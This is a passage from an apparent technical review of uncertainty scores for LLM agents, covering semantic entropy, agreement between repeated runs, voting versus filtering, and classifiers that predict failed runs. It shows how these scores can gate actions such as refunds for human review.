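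Another way to need fewer samples is to get more information from each one. With two samples, the count-based score is 0 nats if they agree and 0.69 if they differ. A score of 0 indicates certainty, but two matching samples are only weak evidence of it. Ciosek and colleagues instead use Bayesian estimation, which starts from a prior belief about how probability might spread over the groups and updates it with each sample. Their basic estimator adds a small number α to the count of every possible group, including groups that have not appeared, and computes the expected entropy. With three possible groups and α = 1, the expected entropy is 0.83 nats before any samples and 0.78 after two that agree. It continues to fall gradually as more samples match.

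The full estimator also uses the strings' probabilities. If the first sampled call has a probability of 0.95, the group of calls that share its meaning must have at least that probability, so the entropy has to be low whatever the other samples would have been. It keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough, so harder prompts get more samples. On average, this needed 41% fewer samples than the method of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. With Llama 3.2 on TriviaQA, the Bayesian estimator reached 0.768 with two samples, while counting reached 0.775 with five. To get this saving, an agent's designer would need access to token probabilities and would have to collect examples from the agent's own tasks, because the full estimator learns from past prompts how many different meanings to expect.

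*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids sampling at the moment of decision by predicting semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token and layer. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. To train one, Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy, labelled it high or low, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state of a single answer. They did not need to know which answers were correct. The probes predicted high entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 on short answers, and did only slightly worse with the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A gate could use such a probe to stop an agent before it drafts an action.

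Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe tracked the model's uncertainty or some superficial feature of the questions. When they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no prompts with passages.

Semantic entropy probes predicted wrong answers on new kinds of questions better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC, but not as well as full semantic entropy. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues trained their "semantic entropy probes" on labels of correct and incorrect answers, so their results do not test this method. The results do suggest that hidden states contain useful information about tool calls. A different probe trained on error labels reached 0.86 to 0.93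 on those calls, although its training and test data came from the same dataset. Both kinds of probe require access to hidden states, so outside developers cannot use them with closed models.

### How far apart the groups are

Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. If seven samples are refunds of $40, two are refunds of $41 and one is a refund of $42, the entropy is 0.80 nats. It is still 0.80 nats if the last refund is $400 instead of $42.

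Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, make this objection and propose scores that include distance. Their cosine dispersion converts each sampled answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between all pairs:

CD = Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ πⱼ Dᵢⱼ

Here πᵢ is the weight of answer i, which is 1/10 for ten samples, and Dᵢⱼ is one minus the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of answers i and j. The more two answers differ in meaning, the more they add to the score. A second score, barycentric transport, groups the answers by entailment, then measures how far the centre of each group lies from the weighted average of all the centres. It ignores variation within a group, so paraphrases do not increase it.

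Text embeddings may be a poor measure of distance for payments, since "$40" and "$400" look so alike, but the formula works with other distances. If Dᵢⱼ is the difference in dollars, the refunds of $40, $41 and $42 score 0.60 dollars, and replacing the $42 with $400 raises the score to about 65 dollars, so a gate could tell the two cases apart.

Zhang and colleagues developed their argument for reinforcement learning, where some methods use semantic entropy to decide how strongly a model should learn from each question. They found that their scores tracked the variation in the resulting training updates better than entropy did, but they did not test whether distance helps to predict errors or gate actions. The spread in dollars also measures something different from the chance of being wrong. An agent choosing between refunds of $40 and $41 may be wrong half the time, but each error would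 cost only one dollar. A designer might therefore use entropy to estimate the risk of an error and the spread to estimate its cost.

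## Agreement between repeated answers and repeated runs

When seven of an agent's ten sampled actions are a $40 refund, 70% of the samples agree. This share is the agreement score. For k samples or runs on a task x, it is

s(x) = maxₐ (number of samples that give a) / k

Like count-based semantic entropy, the score works with closed models and requires a rule for deciding when two actions are the same. However, it doesn't depend on how the remaining samples divide, so a 7-3 split and a 7-1-1-1 split both score 0.7.

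A designer can resample only the next action or repeat the whole run. Resampling the next action takes less compute, but every sample starts from the same history. If the agent has already looked up the wrong order, it may choose to refund that order in every sample. A fresh run from the customer's first message gives the agent another chance to find the right order, but requires repeating every step in between.

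### Voting and filtering

Voting replaces the agent's answer with the most common one, so some answer always goes ahead. Only filtering is a gate, because it blocks an answer unless enough samples agree. In the refund example, voting would issue the $40 refund, while a filter that required 80% agreement would hold the case for a person to review.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 worked solutions per problem and took the most common final answer. This voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. They found that agreement was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied a similar idea to prose. They compared each sentence of a GPT-3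 biography with 20 further samples, expecting invented facts to differ from one sample to the next.

Newer models gain less from voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains level off early and that accuracy sometimes declines at high sample counts. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, had eight models answer each question from the law school admission test five times. Voting had no meaningful effect on their scores, and six of the models already answered more than 90% of the questions correctly with a single sample.

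### What extra samples expose

Suppose an agent makes a particular error with probability q each time it attempts a task. If k attempts are independent, they all contain the error with probability qᵏ, in which case a filter that requires unanimity accepts the erroneous answer.

| Chance of the error per sample | Unanimous in 3 | Unanimous in 5 | Unanimous in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
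| 0.9 | 72.9% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Five samples expose nearly every error that the agent makes half the time, but they miss most errors that it makes nine times in ten. No number of samples exposes an error that it always makes. If the agent takes the right action with probability 0.9, a filter that requires all five samples to agree will stop that action 41% of the time.

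Voting depends on which answer is the most likely. With two possible answers and a probability p of the right one, an odd number k of votes gives the right majority with probability

P = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j above k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of k. Five votes raise a p of 0.6 to 0.68 but lower a p of 0.4 to 0.32. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows this effect in a model that graded agents' coding work against yes-or-no criteria. On the fifth of criteria where the model was usually wrong, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven. Some of that drop is built in, because the same set of votes determined which criteria counted as usually wrong.

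Voting can make a right answer less likely on most hard questions and still raise average accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other, but average accuracy rose by three to four points because that chance rose a great deal on a few questions. Even in the group of questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other.

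With more than two possible answers, a correct one can also lose the vote when the samples disagree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, had models plan disaster-response work with 26 tools, generating around 30 plans for each of 183 tasks. Voting passed over a correct plan on 10 to 19% of tasks. Where a wrong plan won outright, there were typically five distinct valid plans, compared with two across all tasks, so a filter could often have detected disagreement. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence is unlikely to fix this. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and weighting did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of them.

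Filtering did better on short answers in an experiment from 2026. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues) gave 130 prompts to each of four OpenAI and Anthropic models and sampled five answers per prompt. Of the 421 cases with unanimous answers, 9.5% were wrong, compared with 61.6% of the 99 with split answers. Stopping every split case would therefore hold up 19% of the answers and catch 60% of the errors. In the other 40 errors, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times.

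### Ten runs on each of 200 questions

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, compared voting and filtering on whole agent runs. The agent had to answer 200 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two of ten paragraphs, using tools to search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Four models each attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. Mehta then repeatedly drew three of the ten runs and either took their majority answer (voting) or accepted the answer only if all three agreed (filtering).

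| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised scores by 0 to 2 points. Even with ten runs, it added only 4.4 points for Llama and 2.0 for Claude, and it slightly lowered Gemini's score. Filtering added 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but it stopped 38 to 46% of their answers.

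Most of the stopped answers were right. Out of 1,000 questions, a single Claude run would get about 185 wrong. The filter would pass 618 answers, of which 75 would be wrong, so it would stop 110 wrong answers and 272 right ones. For Gemini, about 30% of the stopped answers would be wrong, compared with 28% of all its answers, so the filter would do little better than stopping answers at random.

When Mehta required five matching runs, accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points for Claude and 2.1 for GPT-5, while coverage fell by 6 and 7 points. For Claude, wrong answers that passed the filter fell from 7.5% to 6.4% of all questions, which is roughly what would happen if Claude repeated each of those errors with probability 0.92 in each additional run.

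Mehta calls a task consistently wrong if the majority answer is wrong and the ten runs contain at most two distinct sequences of actions. These made up 5.5% of tasks for Llama, 9% for GPT-5 and Gemini, and 10% for Claude. They accounted for 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, which helps explain why Llama gained the most from both voting and filtering.

Mehta describes the consistently wrong tasks as a limit on what filtering can achieve, but this does not fit Gemini, which gave unanimous wrong answers on 17% of all questions, nearly twice its share of consistently wrong tasks. Gemini probably often reached the same wrong answer in different ways, and a filter that compares only final answers misses those cases. Mehta attributes Gemini's poor result to its high ratio of consistently wrong tasks to tasks where its runs varied but the majority was right, but by that ratio Claude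 and GPT-5 should have done even worse.

Agreement also predicted failures only moderately well. The entropy of the ten answers predicted a wrong majority answer with an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama, 0.69 for GPT-5 and 0.62 for Claude. For Gemini, the number of distinct action sequences was a better predictor than entropy. The agents' own confidence ratings did worse than agreement. On 100 of the questions, with five runs each, these ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55 for Llama, GPT-5 and Claude, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for consistency between runs.

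A designer can require three matching runs without any labelled data. Mehta found that this rule gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and coverage as a threshold chosen on labelled questions. But without labels, the designer would not have known that three matching runs meant 88% accuracy for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini.

The designer also needs to check that the runs can differ. Gemini at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs because its endpoint did not fully apply the temperature setting. The endpoint did so only after Mehta changed a second sampling setting. An agreement filter on an endpoint with this problem would pass almost everything.

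### Difficulty, wrong labels and a second benchmark

Agreement might only measure difficulty, since agents could both disagree and fail on hard questions. To test this, Mehta grouped the questions by the average accuracy of all four models, and compared tasks with at most two action sequences to tasks with at least four. Across all questions, the more consistent tasks had higher accuracy by 18 to 45 points. Among the 132 easy questions, the gap shrank to 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. On the 32 medium questions, the more consistent tasks had higher accuracy for every model, though some groups had as few as six tasks. On the 36 hard questions, they had lower accuracy for three of the four models.

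Difficulty therefore explains much of the association, and for Claude perhaps all of it. The control may be too strict, since each model's own accuracy is part of the difficulty measure. A gate can still make use of difficulty, because most errors occur on hard tasks. But an agent that handles a narrow range of requests, all about equally hard, would benefit less than the overall figures suggest.

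The reversal on hard questions came partly from faulty marking. Mehta's program accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, so the program rejected "Pasek and Paul" when the reference was "Pasek & Paul". It marked 52 consistent results on hard questions as wrong, but an annotator judged about 30% of them to be right. Under a marking rule based on shared words, all four models were more accurate on the consistent tasks than on the inconsistent ones. If 30% of the unanimous errors in the main test were also marking mistakes, the true error rate after filtering would be about 9% instead of 12 to 13%. The program could also err the other way, by accepting an answer that named both the right person and a wrong one.

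Mehta also ran the four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with five runs per task. The models ranked in the same order of consistency as on HotpotQA, with Claude the most consistent and Llama the least. Mehta measured consistency here by how much the number of steps varied between runs, and for most tasks did not report whether the agent had fixed the bug. The matching order is evidence that consistency is a stable trait of a model, but not that agreement between runs predicts correct code.

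A follow-up, *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), did test the code. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but on 19 of the 50 tasks all five patches failed the project's tests. For Claude, this happened on seven tasks. Failed patches for the same task were far more alike than patches for different tasks, but they were not identical. For GPT-5, their textual overlap was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. A filter that required matching text would stop nearly all of these failures, but probably many correct patches too. Grouping patches by their approach to the bug could let many of the failures through.

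### What three matching runs establish

Three runs are a small sample, and Mehta gives a bound on how far the observed agreement may be from the true value. Let s* be the probability of the model's most likely answer, which is the agreement that an unlimited number of runs would show. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|s − s*| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2k )

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations can stray from its expected value. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. If three runs all agree, the bound guarantees only that s* is at least 0.22, so Mehta calls it vacuous at three runs. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take 185 runs. Mehta's proof applies the inequality to one fixed answer, but the score uses whichever answer is most common in the runs, so a strict version of the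 bound may need a wider margin.

If an answer has a probability of 0.37, three runs will all produce it about 5% of the time. Three matching runs are therefore reasonable evidence that the answer's probability is above 0.37. Ten matching runs are equally good evidence that it is above 0.74.

The bound concerns agreement, not correctness, however many runs there are, because its formula doesn't include the correct answer. If an agent would refund the wrong card in every run, s* is 1, and more runs only make the designer more certain that the agent will choose that card again.

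### Independence between runs

The bound assumes that the runs are independent once the task is fixed. Mehta's runs met this condition because each used a fresh random seed and tools that only read from a fixed set of texts. A refund agent working on a live database would violate it, because once one run has returned the water bottle, the order allows no further returns in the next run. Giving each run its own copy of the database avoids this.

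Independent runs can still share an error. Suppose an agent fails in 20% of its runs, and its runs on any given task are independent. If it had a 20% chance of failing each task, three runs would all fail on 0.8% of tasks, and at least two would fail on about 10%. If it instead always failed on a fifth of the tasks and never on the others, three runs would all fail on 20% of tasks, and majority voting would not lower the failure rate.

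Agents are often closer to the all-or-nothing case. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of its runs. It succeeded in all eight runs on 77 tasks and failed in all eight on 28. If it had had the same 68% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded every time on about seven tasks and failed every time on none.

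*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) found a similar problem when language models emulated individual voters. If runs were independent and each erred with probability at most δ < 1/2, the chance that a majority of K runs was wrong would be at most exp(−2K(1/2 − δ)²), which falls quickly as K grows. But for the worst-represented group of voters, the majority vote of five runs was no more accurate than a single run. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of voters. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to dependence between runs. The simpler explanation is that the model errs more than half the time for some voters, so even independent runs would not help.

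### Actions that cannot be undone

A filter that leaves an error rate of 12 to 13% is too weak to approve irreversible actions by itself. Suppose again that a human check costs $4 and always finds the error. Skipping the check costs, on average, 0.12 times the cost of an error, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs less than about $33. A wrong refund of $54 is above that limit, so checking every refund would be cheaper than trusting three matching runs. If the true error rate is 9%, because some of the answers marked wrong were right, the limit rises only to $44.

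An agent that makes fewer errors to begin with would also have fewer left after filtering, but the relative improvement in Mehta's experiment may carry over. Filtering cut the error rate by about a third for Claude, two fifths for GPT-5 and half for Llama. If an agent paid the wrong account in 2% of cases, a similar filter might reduce this to between 1.0 and 1.3%. For payments of $5,000, the average loss would still be at least $50 per approved payment, far more than the cost of a check.

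Disagreement between runs is therefore a good reason to stop an irreversible action, but agreement is not enough to approve one. The errors that remain when runs agree are mostly ones the model would repeat, so the next check should use different evidence, for example by comparing the account number with the customer's record.

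## Predicting whether a whole agent run succeeds

Benchmarks such as τ²-bench label each run a success or failure after the last turn. A turn is one action, either a tool call or a message, and the observation that follows it. A score that predicts this label has to cover the whole run. Scores based on token probabilities are computed for each turn, so the designer must combine perhaps fifteen values into one. Agreement between whole runs is also harder to define, because two runs may reach the same result, such as a refund, through different actions.

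### Combining scores across turns

Oh and colleagues treat the uncertainty of a run as an aggregate of the uncertainties of its turns, but many aggregates are possible. If sᵢ is the confidence score of turn i in a run of T turns, the simplest choices are the mean of the scores, their minimum, the first score s₁ and the last score s_T. A weighted mean,

g = Σ wᵢ sᵢ / Σ wᵢ

can favour late turns (wᵢ = i) or early ones (wᵢ = T − i + 1).

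Suppose an agent scores 0.60 on the ninth of ten turns, where it issues a refund, and 0.98 on every other turn. The mean is 0.942, the minimum is 0.60, and the first and last scores are both 0.98. The mean and minimum would be the same if the 0.60 had come from an oddly worded greeting in the first turn, although a greeting puts no money at risk. The minimum also tends to fall as a run gets longer, since every extra turn is another chance of a low score.

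Bouchard and Chauhan tried the four simple rules with three token scores, on five models and four datasets. These are the 240 results mentioned earlier, 91 of which were worse than guessing. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the mean sequence probability predicted success with an AUROC of 0.725, the highest of these results on τ²-bench. The first turn's sequence probability alone had an AUROC of 0.228, and a mean weighted towards early turns had an AUROC of 0.79.

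Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.228 into 0.772, but whether to reverse it can depend on the domain. For gpt-4o-mini, the minimum length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. Holding back the least confident telecom runs would have left a lower success rate among the rest than holding back runs at random. A designer needs labelled runs from the same domain to know whether to reverse the score.

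No combination worked well everywhere. The best one on τ²-bench, the sequence probability of the last turn, averaged 0.53 over the fifteen model-domain pairs. Choosing the best combination for each pair after seeing the labels raised the average to 0.62. More elaborate weights, some based on how far the conversation had drifted from the task, gave about 0.43.

In a preliminary test, *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) also found that token scores did worse than chance on τ²-bench. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on retail tasks. Random scores, which should get about 0.5, got 0.441 and 0.472 in the same test. The results are therefore noisy, but probably not noisy enough to explain the 0.205.

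The last turn seems to be more useful when it contains the agent's answer. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models in an agent that searched the web and then answered research questions. Of six ways to combine scores across steps, using only the last step's score usually worked best for perplexity, and taking the maximum worked best for entropy. But perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.85, depending on the model and the set of questions.

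The agent's stated confidence at its last step did much better, averaging 0.85. When Li and colleagues compared it on two of the models with scores based on eight complete runs, it beat those scores too, except on one benchmark of expert-level questions. The last turn is less informative in customer-service runs, possibly because they often end with a goodbye, well after the action that decides whether they succeed.

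### Comparing runs by their actions

Suppose an agent handles the same return request three times. In run A, it greets the customer, looks up the customer's profile, looks up the order, asks for confirmation and returns the water bottle. In run B, it does the two look-ups in the opposite order. In run C, it repeats the steps of run A but returns the pet bed by mistake.

Bouchard and Chauhan used four measures that compare only action types. An action's type is the name of the tool it calls, or "message" for anything the agent writes to the customer.

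- First-action consistency is 1 if both runs start with the same type of action, and 0 otherwise.
- Action-set consistency is the number of types that appear in both runs, divided by the number that appear in either.
- Action-distribution consistency compares how often each type occurs. It is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two sets of shares that is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no type in common.
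- Action-edit consistency is 1 − d/n, where n is the length of the longer run and d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of types into the other.

A fifth measure uses a separate model to read two transcripts and decide whether the runs reached the same outcome. The model is prompted to compare the net changes and ignore wording, harmless look-ups and the order of calls. It does not judge whether either outcome is correct.

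| Measure | A and B (look-ups swapped) | A and C (wrong item returned) |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 1 |
| Action set | 1 | 1 |
| Action distribution | 1 | 1 |
| Action edit | 0.6 | 1 |
| Same outcome, if the judge model is right | 1 | 0 |

Swapping the look-ups takes two substitutions in a sequence of five, so the edit score falls to 0.6 even though the customer gets the same refund. Returning the wrong item doesn't lower any of the first four scores, because the item number is an argument and arguments don't count toward those scores. A designer who cares about the refund would use the judge's verdict or compare the database changes directly.

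The judge in the experiment, a small Gemini model, was fairly accurate. Bouchard and Chauhan checked it on 1,365 pairs of retail and airline runs for which the final databases showed whether the two runs were equivalent. Of the pairs the judge labeled equivalent, 88% were equivalent, and it found 93% of all the equivalent pairs. On the airline tasks, replacing it with a larger model changed the AUROC by at most 0.062.

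They also tried comparing only the final messages from each run, using an entailment model to check for contradictions. The final message is the part of a run most like a single answer, but it is often just the agent's account of what it did.

### Accuracy and cost on four datasets

Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best score in each family for each pair of model and dataset, and the table gives the average AUROC of those scores. The agreement scores compare the original run of each task with the three sampled runs.

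| Family | Scores to choose from | Extra runs per task | Extra model calls per task | Average of the best AUROCs | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Action types | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Closing message | 1 | 3 | 6, to a small local model | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Judged outcome | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

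The judged outcome is a single score, so a designer who chose it in advance would have got the same 0.69. The action-type average of 0.71 depends on knowing which of the four measures to use, and their results differed widely. First-action consistency averaged only 0.54 on τ²-bench, because nearly every run there begins with a message. With gpt-oss-20b on BFCL, first-action consistency scored 0.71 and edit consistency scored 0.29.

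The judge adds about $0.002 per task. The main cost is the three extra runs, which make the agent about four times as expensive. Fewer runs save money but weaken the signal. On τ²-bench, the judged-outcome score averaged 0.63 with one extra run and 0.68 with three, where it was still rising.

It is unclear from these numbers whether agreement predicts success better than self-assessment, which needs one extra call. On the 50 airline tasks, the best agreement score had a higher AUROC than the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B (0.87 against 0.43). For gpt-4o-mini, the judged-outcome score had an AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.81. The intervals typically extended 0.10 on either side, or 0.17 when a dataset had fewer than 20 successes or 20 failures.

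Bouchard and Chauhan also tried a much simpler score, the number of turns in the original run, with fewer turns taken as a sign of success. Across the fifteen pairs of model and domain on τ²-bench, it averages about 0.66, nearly as high as the 0.68 for judged outcomes with three extra runs. With MiniMax-M3 on the airline tasks, it reached 0.78 and beat every uncertainty score in the main comparison. Turn count predicts success partly because τ²-bench automatically fails any run that reaches the step limit. Still, a designer should check whether an uncertainty score adds any predictive value beyond run length before using more runs.

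Agreement was also a poor sign of success when the agent usually failed. On τ²-bench, the judge found matching outcomes in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22% where only one succeeded and 40% where both failed. Because failures were so common, over a third of matching pairs were two failed runs. A stronger agent would produce fewer of these pairs. With gpt-4o-mini on telecom, where it succeeded on only 11% of tasks, the judged-outcome score had an AUROC of 0.34, worse than chance (0.5).

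### Repeating a run with a real customer

All these scores describe finished runs, and by then the agent has already issued the refund. To use them in a gate, a designer would have to let the agent work on a copy of the database and apply its changes to the real one only after the run passes the check.

The extra runs also need a customer for the agent to talk to. In τ²-bench a language model plays the customer, so the researchers could repeat every conversation, and their agreement scores reflect variation in both the agent and the simulated customer. A real customer won't have the same conversation four times. The designer could simulate the customer, but the simulation might get their wishes wrong in every run.

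Another option is to keep the conversation fixed and resample only the agent's next action. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this for gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks, sampling five alternatives at each of 647 points. The best-performing score based on these samples predicted success with an AUROC of 0.59. With only 12 successes among the 50 tasks, this AUROC is hard to distinguish from chance (0.5) or from the 0.65 for repeated runs.

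Bouchard and Chauhan warn that treating any of their scores as a trustworthy safety gate without validating it for the specific model and domain "could produce false assurance" and let confident but wrong actions through. The sign changes in their token scores support this warning. A gate with the sign wrong would hold up mostly good runs and approve a larger share of bad ones, and no one could detect the mistake from the scores alone.

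### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

Comparing actions by their position in a run can be misleading. If the agent makes one extra look-up at the start, every later action moves down a place and appears to disagree. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, compare actions taken in the same state instead. They merge ten runs of a task into one graph, in which each node is a state and each arrow is an action. For a state v, the agreement is

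S(v) = pairs of runs that take the same action at v / all pairs of runs that visit v

In expectation, if runs choose independently, this equals the chance that two runs reaching that state take the same action. A state that only one run visits gets zero. The score for the task weights each state by n(v), the number of runs that visit it:

S = Σ n(v) S(v) / total number of actions in all runs

In one example, an agent has to put a saltshaker on a cabinet in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Five of the ten runs start by looking around, and the other five go straight to a countertop. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 agree on the first action, so the first state scores 0.44. All ten runs later reach a second countertop, continue identically from there, and succeed. A designer could see from the graph that the runs disagreed only about where to search first.

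Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-mini on ALFWorld, AppWorld (where agents operate apps through code) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). GraphACM had an average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.769 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.729 for the best of six earlier agreement measures. Action-set consistency averaged 0.680. Counting distinct action sequences, as Mehta did, averaged 0.632 and was close to chance on AppWorld.

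Comparing the arguments of actions as well as their names mattered most when the names were generic. On ALFWorld, "go to" made up 41 to 60% of the steps, and GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.807 when the comparison ignored the destination. On AppWorld, where the agents used around 200 different functions, ignoring arguments made little difference and helped slightly on average. Ignoring them would be a mistake for refunds, where the argument may be the amount or the account.

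The method did worst on WebShop, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.72. On some tasks, all ten runs failed despite high agreement between them. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because every purchase follows the same pattern of searching, clicking on a product, choosing options and buying, whether or not the product is the right one. Many refund requests probably follow a similarly fixed pattern.

The score may predict success on ALFWorld partly because it reflects run length. Failed tasks took 46 to 48 steps on average, close to the limit of 50, while successful ones took 15 to 23. A long, wandering run passes through many states that no other run visits, and each of these lowers the score. Ma and colleagues did not use run length as a baseline.

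A designer using GraphACM must also decide when two states count as the same. On AppWorld, the researchers defined the state by the successful calls that changed data and the information the agent had already read. A refund agent's state would also have to include what the customer had said, which is much harder to match between runs. Ma and colleagues caution that high consistency does not guarantee correct or safe behaviour and "should not be used alone to authorize consequential agent actions."

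### A classifier trained on past runs

Training a classifier requires examples of failed runs. Computing the agreement scores does not, although a designer still needs labelled runs to check them. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin trained a classifier to predict failures of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes software bugs. Its AUROC was 0.89 ± 0.02, higher than the averages for GraphACM and for every family in Bouchard and Chauhan's comparison, though the tasks were different.

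The method splits the agent's written reasoning into chunks. A language model picks the more abstract chunk in each pair it compares, and a statistical ranking model turns these comparisons into a score for each chunk. The scores form a curve that rises and falls as the agent moves between broad plans and small details. The classifier, a set of decision trees built with the LightGBM software, predicts failure from the curve's shape.

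To train the classifier, the designer must first collect past runs labelled as successes or failures. For bug fixes, a project's automated tests can often supply the labels. For refunds, someone would have to check each past case against the shop's policy and the customer's request. If the agent fails in 2% of runs, they would have to check about 5,000 runs to find 100 failures.

The signal also depends on the model and the task. In a companion paper, *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin report negative results on multiple-choice science questions and on reasoning written by Qwen3-30B. A designer would therefore need to revalidate the classifier after changing the agent's model.

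### Hard tasks and failed attempts

An AUROC of 0.89 may partly reflect differences in how hard the tasks are. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two bugs in the web framework Django. An agent solved one bug in nine of ten runs and the other in only one of ten. Suppose a score gives every run on the first bug a failure risk of 0.1 and every run on the second a risk of 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.5 among runs on the same bug, because those runs all have the same score.

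The overall figure is a weighted average of these two kinds of comparison:

AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

Here w is the share of success–failure pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. In the two-bug example, w is 0.18. In the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was below 0.0007, so the overall AUROC hardly depends on how well a score separates successful from failed attempts at the same task.

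On 80,036 SWE-agent runs, a score based only on how often the same model failed its other attempts at the task reached 0.945. A similar score on τ²-bench had a median of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent set-up. Neither score uses any information from the run being judged, so a classifier could reach 0.89 mostly by recognising hard bugs.

Another result suggests that Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin's classifier detects more than problem difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.2 made five attempts at each of a set of olympiad-level science problems, and they used the classifier to discard weak attempts. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 68.0%, while a perfect choice among the five attempts would have given about 83%. If the classifier was choosing between attempts at the same problem, as the comparison with a perfect choice implies, difficulty alone can't explain the gain.

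The other experiments can't show whether these measures distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task. Bouchard and Chauhan labelled one run per task, so their AUROCs only compare runs of different tasks. Ma and colleagues labelled whole tasks, counting a task as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded. High scores in either experiment could come entirely from separating easy tasks from hard ones.

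A difficulty score is enough for some gates. A shop could use one to send complicated returns to a person and let the agent handle the rest. But you can't tell from the score when the agent has just got a return wrong that it usually gets right. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how well features of the run itself detect such failures, using complete runs by 17 models. The AUROC was 0.726 overall, but only 0.587 when they compared attempts by the same model at the same task.

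## Judging the next action while the run is under way

A gate on a live agent has to judge an action, such as issuing a refund, before the agent takes it. The gate has only the history so far and the proposed action to work with, and it usually can't restart the conversation. But it can sample the model's next action several times before any tool runs.

### Resampling from a fixed history

Suppose an agent has looked up an order and proposes a refund. The gate freezes the history at that point, including the instructions, the messages and the tool results. It sends this history to the model five times, with fresh reasoning each time, and collects the five proposed calls without executing them. It then groups the calls that would have the same effect and chooses a response:

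- Allow the call if all five samples refund the same amount to the same card.
- Ask the customer if the samples split between two cards and only the customer knows which one to use.
- Check the database if the samples differ on a recorded fact, such as the price paid.
- Escalate to a person if neither a question nor a look-up would settle the matter, or if the payment is too large to approve on agreement alone.

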